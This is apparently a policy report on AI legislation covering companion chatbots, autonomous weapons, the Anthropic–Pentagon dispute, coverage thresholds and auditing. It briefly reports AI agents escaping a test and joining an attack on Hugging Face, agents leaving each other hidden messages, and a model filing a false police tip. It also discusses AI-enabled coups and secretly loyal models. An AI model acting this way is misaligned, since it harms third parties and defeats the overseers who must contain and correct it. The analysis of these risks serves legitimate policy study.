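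Legislators have reason for some caution when companies help draft chatbot rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI supported SB 1119. Such support may mean that a bill is workable, or that it leaves out the products that matter to the company. Legislators can check whether a bill's definition of a companion covers the assistants that most teenagers use.

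### Why a lesser danger can come early

Companion chatbots will rank low on any list ordered by the chance of catastrophe, and the survey of 272 experts placed overreliance on AI only 20th of 24 risks by severity. Their total harm can still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad reply causes the death of one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million people with suicidal intent each week. That would be 12 deaths a week and more than 50 within five weeks, but they would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident. If good replies saved two people in every 100,000, the product would prevent more deaths than it caused, and the case for regulation would depend on making bad replies rarer without losing the good ones.

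Companion chatbots are also unusually ready for regulation. The companies and products are easy to identify, and the rules don't depend on forecasts about future models. States have already drafted and debated rules, which saves legislators time. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because a legislature can change a time limit, for example, the following year.

Nobody knows how much harm these rules will prevent. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued, but a rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection. A legislature could ask for the rate of inadequate responses in a random sample of real crisis conversations, as judged by outside clinicians, with users' identities strictly protected. Companies could also introduce new default settings for some users before others, which would give legislators a controlled comparison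 that includes teenagers, something they now lack.

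## Autonomous weapons and concentration of power

Legislatures have passed several laws on companion chatbots but few on two much larger dangers: governments letting software choose whom to kill, and governments using it to escape the usual checks on their power. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act do little about either danger because of their exemptions for government and military activity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no separate section on either, so a legislator who relies on its summary of the evidence could overlook both. The two dangers are connected because a ruler who can use force without soldiers doesn't have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

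### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself (Sari, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but adds that the user can't know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike, because it reacts to its surroundings and to a general target profile.

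By this definition, autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, detects an incoming missile, evaluates the threat, fires and checks whether it hit, without operator input. A drone that searches a town for people to attack meets the same definition but endangers bystanders far more. AI makes such a drone more practical by recognizing more varied targets in more cluttered places.

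Military planners classify human control by what a person does during an attack. With a human "in the loop," the machine suggests targets and a person approves each strike. With a human "on the loop," the weapon attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop," nobody can intervene after launch. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two.

Human approval can be a very weak safeguard in practice. The ICRC treats AI that advises commanders as a separate concern from autonomous weapons. But if that software proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds to consider each. A law that requires human approval should also specify what the person must check.

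### US policy and the UN talks

American policy allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

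The department wrote this directive and can change it. Congress has mainly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports on which autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. The conference ended on November 21 with only a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc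 (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States. Because the convention works by consensus, one country can block negotiations again in 2028.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they can operate. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) warned that such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, which the laws of war forbid. It is also harder to hold commanders responsible, because a commander who didn't know whom the weapon would strike can plausibly deny intending the result. Supporters also want a treaty before armies come to depend on these weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already in use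 and spreading fast, but ABC News reported that they hadn't yet been widely deployed.

The military case against a treaty rests largely on speed and jamming. Nobody could approve every shot at a swarm of missiles fast enough. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that drones need, and a drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working. Cheating would also be easy, because inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone attack without human approval. Some defenders of autonomy add that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge.

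The argument that humans react too slowly justifies the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but not a drone that hunts individuals. The ICRC's proposal would still allow missile defenses. The argument that weapons need autonomy in case their communications are jammed is harder to answer, because a drone pursuing infantry can also lose its link to its operator. Verification is the treaty's worst problem, and I don't think its supporters have solved it.

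Willing countries could negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A single legislature can still act without a treaty. Congress could require a named person to approve any attack on people, with an exemption for defenses against missiles and other objects.

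### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The law leaves so much open that a supplier's contract can set the strictest limits on an army's use of AI. American defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

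Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

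On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day.

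The courts have since disagreed, partly because the department relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a broader 2018 law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

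Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Training Claude to behave in certain ways could therefore count as manipulating the product, even if Anthropic meant well. Dissenting, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

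The exclusion remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

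Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) also reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

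Thayer (2026), defending the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. The department also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Both are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin said it was free to do, but much weaker reasons to punish the supplier that refused.

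"Any lawful use" also rules out only what the law prohibits, and federal law does not ban autonomous weapons. The court cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that objects, so even if Anthropic wins, Congress will still have to decide whether the military may use AI in these ways.

### How AI could remove a check on power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Employees can also constrain companies, though to a lesser degree. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. AI that did these people's jobs would not resign or leak documents, and it would refuse orders only if its developer had trained it to.

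A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people stays secret less than 1% of the time, while one that needs 20 people and a lot of AI stays secret about 82% of the time. Real plotters would do better than this because they choose loyal accomplices, but they would still gain a great deal from needing fewer of them.

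*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this idea. It argues that seizing power has always required many willing people, but that AI may become able to do their work, including planning, hacking, weapons design, administration and eventually operating armed robots. Only a few organizations can build the most capable systems, so a few executives or officials could end up directing them.

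Those leaders could openly deploy AI that obeys them instead of the law, or keep the strongest abilities for themselves. They could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them, and it might pass that loyalty on to the models it helps build. If an army later adopted one of those models, the loyalty would come with it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a head of state, a few officers or even a company's leaders could take power by force, or dismantle elections and courts from within.

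The weakest step in the argument is from skill at a computer to control of a country. Soldiers still hold nearly all the weapons, and a company with excellent software but no robots can't occupy a parliament. Davidson and colleagues reply that plotters don't need to replace a whole army, because some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions while other units stood aside. But the units that stood aside may have sympathized with the plotters or expected them to win. Soldiers might be more willing to fight machines controlled by one person.

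Plotters would also need more dependable AI than anyone has today. In July OpenAI could not confine its agents to a test, and some agents refused to join the others' attack on Hugging Face. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably would help plotters too, unless developers also train the models to refuse illegal orders.

The argument is stronger for a government already in office, which commands an army and may mainly need to watch its opponents. Suppose an analyst needs an hour a month to review one person's messages, purchases and movements. Watching 260 million American adults would take about 1.6 million full-time analysts, any of whom could tell a journalist about the program. If AI did each review for 10 cents, the program would cost $26 million a month and need only a small staff. As long as people hold most of the weapons, a government gradually entrenching itself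 this way seems a more realistic danger than a company suddenly seizing power.

### Which rules exist and which are ideas

Most proposals to prevent this have some related law behind them, but usually not a law written for the purpose.

| Proposal | Related legal text | Still an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on government use | EU AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police but exempts the military | No single official may command a large automated force |
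| Checks for hidden loyalties | None in the US state laws on frontier models | Outside auditors search models and training records |
| Shared access to capabilities | California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster | Legislatures, courts and watchdogs get models as capable as the executive's |
| Competition law | US antitrust statutes and EU merger rules apply to AI companies | Merger reviews consider political power as well as prices |
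| Transparency about control | New York's RAISE Act requires a statement of ownership | Developers publish who can change a model's instructions |

Hidden loyalties are the least regulated of these risks, but some evidence suggests that auditors could find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. These results are probably optimistic, because a real conspirator would hide the goal more carefully and might tamper with the records. They still suggest that an audit law should guarantee access to the weights and training data. Illinois could include a check for hidden loyalties in its audits from 2028.

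Sharing access and encouraging competition conflict with other priorities. Publishing a model's weights is one of the surest ways to stop a single group from monopolizing its abilities, but it also gives those abilities to anyone planning a biological attack or cyberattack. More competition makes it harder for one company to dominate but may speed up the race to automate AI research. A safer compromise would give courts, legislatures and opposition parties secure access to strong models without publishing the weights.

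### When the regulator may be the danger

The 272 surveyed experts rated power centralization among the risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. A high rating is usually a reason to give officials more power, but those officials may be part of this danger, and a stronger licensing system could make it worse.

The Anthropic dispute shows how this might happen. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The government could use only purchasing rules and threats. If officials could have revoked a license to train or sell models, they could have threatened the company's whole business. Licensing can also protect the largest companies. A fixed compliance cost of $100 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $500 million.

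Leaving companies alone has risks too, because a few executives would control very powerful systems with little outside review. But a rule can also increase total harm, in which case the share of harm prevented in the formula for its value is negative. Suppose a licensing law cut the chance of a serious abuse of power by a company from 4% to 2% but raised the chance of a serious abuse by the government from 4% to 7%. The combined risk would rise from about 8% to about 9%, and a higher severity rating would lower the law's calculated value further. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so legislators can't assume that the most severe risk calls for the strongest regulator.

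Legislators can still rank the narrower rules in the usual way. Ownership disclosure and audits for hidden loyalties give officials little power to punish a critic, and requiring human approval for attacks on people limits the government itself. When a bill gives officials broad discretion, such as the power to block a training run, legislators should count the risk of abuse among its drawbacks, even if the bill is about biological weapons or automated research.

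## Setting the thresholds that decide who is covered

Each of these rules needs a threshold, a test that decides which models or companies it applies to. Without one, a law written for OpenAI would also cover a student who trains a small model at home. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to decide what a rule should achieve before choosing its threshold. Legislators have five main kinds to choose from.

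| Threshold | What it measures | When officials can know it | How a company could avoid it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Operations used to build a model | Before training starts | Train just under the line | First filter for general-purpose models |
| Demonstrated capability | What a model can do in tests | After testing | Choose easy tests or make little effort | Biological misuse, cyberattacks |
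| Revenue | A company's sales | After the financial year | Give the product away | Sparing small firms from costly duties |
| Research spending | Money put into building AI | From budgets and accounts | Book research as something else | Automated research, agents used internally |
| Users or type of use | A product's reach or purpose | Reach after release, purpose often earlier | Relabel the product or split it up | Companion chatbots, autonomous weapons |

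Most laws and bills on frontier models combine a computation threshold with a financial one.

| Law or bill | Computation (FLOP) | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original bill | 10^26 | More than $100 million spent on training computation |
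| California SB 27 (pending) | 10^25 | More than $1 billion a year spent on frontier research |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| President Biden's 2023 order (rescinded) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |

### Training computation

Computation became the usual trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because it used to predict ability fairly well. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the underlying pattern, in which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its size, training data and computation increase.

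Outsiders can estimate the total number of training operations from how many parameters the model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

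6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model.

Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from less computation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Applying the formula to the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that base model, a third of the EU's threshold.

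On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes training after the initial stage, though a reply there points out that the largest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP, since the claim covers only "most" models. SB 53 requires a release report only for models above 10^26 FLOP, so on McCandlish's account it would not require one for most of this year's Claude models.

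McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. He may be right, but only OpenAI could confirm it, because Anthropic doesn't know how much computation its rivals use.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A lower threshold helps for only a limited time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about three years and four months of progress, or 20 months if they halve it every six months.

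Thresholds can also misjudge a model's ability because of computation used after its initial training. SB 53 counts later training, including reinforcement learning, but each operation used in that training may add much more ability than an operation used in learning to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A reasoning model can also use more computation on each answer. None of the laws in the table counts that computation, so a model that works on an answer for an hour counts as no larger than if it had answered at once.

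### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies with such thresholds. To put a capability threshold in a statute, legislators would have to settle four things.

The first step in setting a threshold would be to define the harm. "Dangerous biological knowledge" is too vague, because it could describe the contents of a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a better example from developers' frameworks: the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

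The next step is to choose a test that stands in for the harm without causing it. The Forum's example, like the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, compares novices who can use the model with novices who can't. The testers should switch off the model's safeguards and try hard to draw out its abilities.

The margin for error determines how the law treats a model when its test result is uncertain. Suppose a law applies to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The laboratory trial's estimate was 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If officials must prove that a model is over the line, this model isn't covered, and companies gain by running trials too small to prove anything. A stricter rule would cover a model until the top of its range falls below two. This model would then be covered, and companies would have a reason to pay for larger trials. The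 stricter rule will cover some harmless models, so it suits duties that are easy to meet or harm that would be hard to reverse.

Finally, the law has to specify who judges whether a threshold has been met. Companies have mostly judged this themselves, and some have changed their own thresholds, as Anthropic did in August with its threshold for new biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyzes the risk. A company that changes a threshold as its model approaches it reverses that order. It can have a good reason, such as a badly designed test, but someone outside the company should approve the change.

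A company that judges whether its own model is covered can also reach the wrong answer even if the threshold stays the same, by choosing a test the model is likely to pass or by stopping testing once it has a reassuring result. A statute could let the company run the test, since it knows the model best, while an outside body chooses the test and reads the raw results.

Even a test that no one games becomes less useful for telling models apart as their scores rise. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. A legal threshold of 95% would therefore never apply to anyone, while one of 85% would soon cover every serious model and no longer separate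 out the dangerous ones.

Virology tests are also becoming less useful for identifying unusual models, since many models now beat the experts. A high score now mainly shows that officials need a harder test. A statute that names a particular test will therefore become outdated, so it is safer to specify the harm in the statute and let an agency replace the test as needed.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

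In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which doesn't depend on any list of dangerous abilities. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of text it has never seen. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The pretraining loss that OpenAI published is the logarithm of perplexity.

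perplexity = e^loss

GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test was about 0.90, a perplexity of about 2.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about two. He doesn't know what those abilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. That is the best argument for his measure, because a capability threshold can cover only the abilities somebody thought to test.

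He wants common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements." One milestone for passing a limit could be developing a successor to today's method of monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning.

Raw scores from different companies aren't comparable, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. A developer that splits the passage into 100 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 130 would report 0.69, and its model would appear to have entered Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that measuring loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compared 19 models, found that such differences can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. Regulators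 could largely fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures but thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks, including that loss ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

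| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

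Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argued that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

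Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents, which gives this concern some support.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity still rose about half as fast as those of the leading open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap if a reasonable outside party judged compliance, because companies could add other limits later.

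Kaplan also wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. His observation that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" suggests that low perplexity could bring a model under a rule, but high perplexity should never exempt it.

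### Regulating companies instead of models

Thresholds based on money usually apply to the company. The case for regulating companies rather than individual models is that many of the dangers come from how a company works, including how it contains its agents, protects its model weights and uses unreleased models. Companies also train many models and change them often, so rules for individual models lead to disputes about when a modified model counts as new. Once a company is covered, all of its models can be, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

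Revenue is the easiest figure to check because accountants already audit it. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue too, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary. But revenue is better for deciding who can afford an audit than who is dangerous, because commercial success often comes after the dangerous work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, when it reportedly lost about $540 million on revenue of $28 million. A $500 million revenue test would not have covered the developer of the world's most capable model.

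Research spending would have revealed much more about OpenAI in 2022, although even its total spending was below SB 27's $1 billion line. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation, because a company that designs its own chips gets more computation for a billion dollars than one that rents chips at market prices. Engineers who improve a product may also improve the next model, so a company has some freedom in what it calls research. A statute therefore needs an accounting definition of research spending.

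The strongest objection is that company thresholds miss small organizations with dangerous specialized tools. Governor Newsom raised a version of it when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released with open weights in 2025, falls far below the usual thresholds. It has 40 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each a separate token. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, and a nonprofit has almost no sales.

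Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make misuse harder, so the model illustrates the gap in coverage but isn't necessarily dangerous itself. Biden's order would have covered it through a separate threshold for biological models, which Evo 2 exceeds by a factor of about 22. Whatever rules apply to large companies, specialized tools need a trigger for coverage based on their data or purpose.

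Thresholds can also be based on user numbers. The EU can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and it presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users. Counting users suits companion chatbots, because their harm grows with the audience, though a small app for lonely teenagers may still deserve basic rules. It is a poor test for biological weapons, where one user is enough to cause the harm. For autonomous weapons, coverage should depend on purpose, because a drone that selects human targets may run a model too small to meet any computation threshold.

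### A filter followed by a test

Legislators can combine these thresholds by using inexpensive measures to choose which models to examine more closely, then a capability test to determine which must meet the strict rule. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, takes a similar approach. It starts with inexpensive preliminary tests and reserves more demanding measures for models that pass a general capability threshold.

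For biological misuse, the filter could select a model that meets any one of four conditions:

- Its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.
- Its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, counting all later training.
- Its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, mostly on biological sequences.
- It scores close to the leading models on a general capability index.

Llama 3.1 would have been covered because of its computation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 is covered because of Anthropic's spending and Evo 2 because of its data. The last condition is there because of DeepSeek's R1, whose base model falls below 10^25 operations and whose developer's spending is hard to verify because the company is foreign. None of these models would face the strict rule yet. Each would only need a quick automated test, and those that did well would go on to a full trial with people.

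Suppose developers release 200 models a year and a full trial costs $2 million. Running full trials on all of them would cost $400 million. If the filter selects 50 models for the quick test, at $20,000 each, and 10 of those go on to a full trial, the total would be $21 million.

Screening this way saves money but misses some dangerous models. If the filter catches 90% of them and the quick test catches 90% of those, 19% escape. An agency could lower the quick-test score that triggers a full trial. If the quick test then caught 98% and sent 20 models to trial instead of 10, the cost would be $41 million and about 12% would escape. For a danger as hard to reverse as a pandemic, the extra $20 million would be well spent.

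Most of the remaining misses would then come from the filter, and improving the quick test can't fix those. For another $300,000, the agency could give the quick test to 15 of the 150 models the filter left out, chosen at random. If any of them did well, the agency would know that the filter's cutoffs were out of date.

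## Choosing the powers of a regulator

Once legislators have set a threshold for which companies a law covers, they have to decide what officials may do to those companies. These powers range in severity from making a company publish documents to forbidding it to release a model without permission.

The 272 experts didn't rate poor oversight of developers, since it isn't a danger in itself, but it may still deserve first place on a legislature's agenda. Rules on biological misuse, cyberattacks, misbehaving agents and automated research all depend on facts that only developers have, and one inspector with access to a company's records can look into all four. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's SB 53 partly on these grounds. The law leaves companies to manage their risks, lets officials check some of their claims, and produces evidence for future legislation.

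Evidence from audits can be valuable even if it prevents no harm directly. Suppose a legislature has time for one of two bills. One would prevent $5 billion in losses and the other would prevent none, but nobody knows which is which. Picking at random would prevent $2.5 billion on average. If audits raised the chance of picking the right bill to 80%, the average would rise to $4 billion, so the audits would be worth $1.5 billion. They would be worth nothing if the legislature would pass the same bill whatever the auditors found.

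Oversight of developers such as OpenAI also leaves many risks unaddressed, including those from DNA suppliers that do not screen their customers, hospitals with outdated software, and military drones.

By December 2026, American legislators had five main texts to compare. Three members of Congress released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act; Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. The advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project are co-sponsoring California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which dates from December 7, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review,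 and Enforcement Act* (2026) from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office.

### Publication duties and whistleblowers

A duty to publish imposes little burden and gives officials few ways to abuse their power, which is probably why the state laws rely on it so heavily. Its weakness is that the company writes the document. The confidential version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, put the company closer to its threshold for accelerated research than the public version suggested.

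Whistleblowers can correct a misleading document if the law protects them. SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages, and some of the team's members may have been ordinary engineers whom SB 53's special protection doesn't cover. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many dangerous things a company can do with AI are legal.

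AB 1 would strengthen protections for whistleblowers, Newsweek reported. A good version would cover contractors and every employee, and would let them show confidential documents to the regulator. Even then, many staff own shares that could lose value if they speak up, and each sees only part of the company. A regulator can use their reports to decide where to look, but it also needs people who are allowed to inspect the company.

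### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether those promises were good enough. An auditor who checks only compliance will approve a company that keeps weak promises. The July version of FRONTIER required the second kind of audit. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, explains that the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations and each very large developer would have to retain one. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

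Anthropic's draft bill has weaker auditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate companies, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But auditors could certify themselves, without needing a license or meeting any standards. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

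A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this prediction. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead of letting them choose. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change helped. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI company's governance.

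Of the five texts, AB 1 follows this model most closely, because the state would assign the evaluators. Congress could bring FRONTIER closer to the model by letting the Commerce Department match verifiers with companies and collect the fees itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits twice a year mostly sees what the company has prepared, whereas an embedded evaluator can read internal discussions and ask staff about them as the work happens. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights.

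OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

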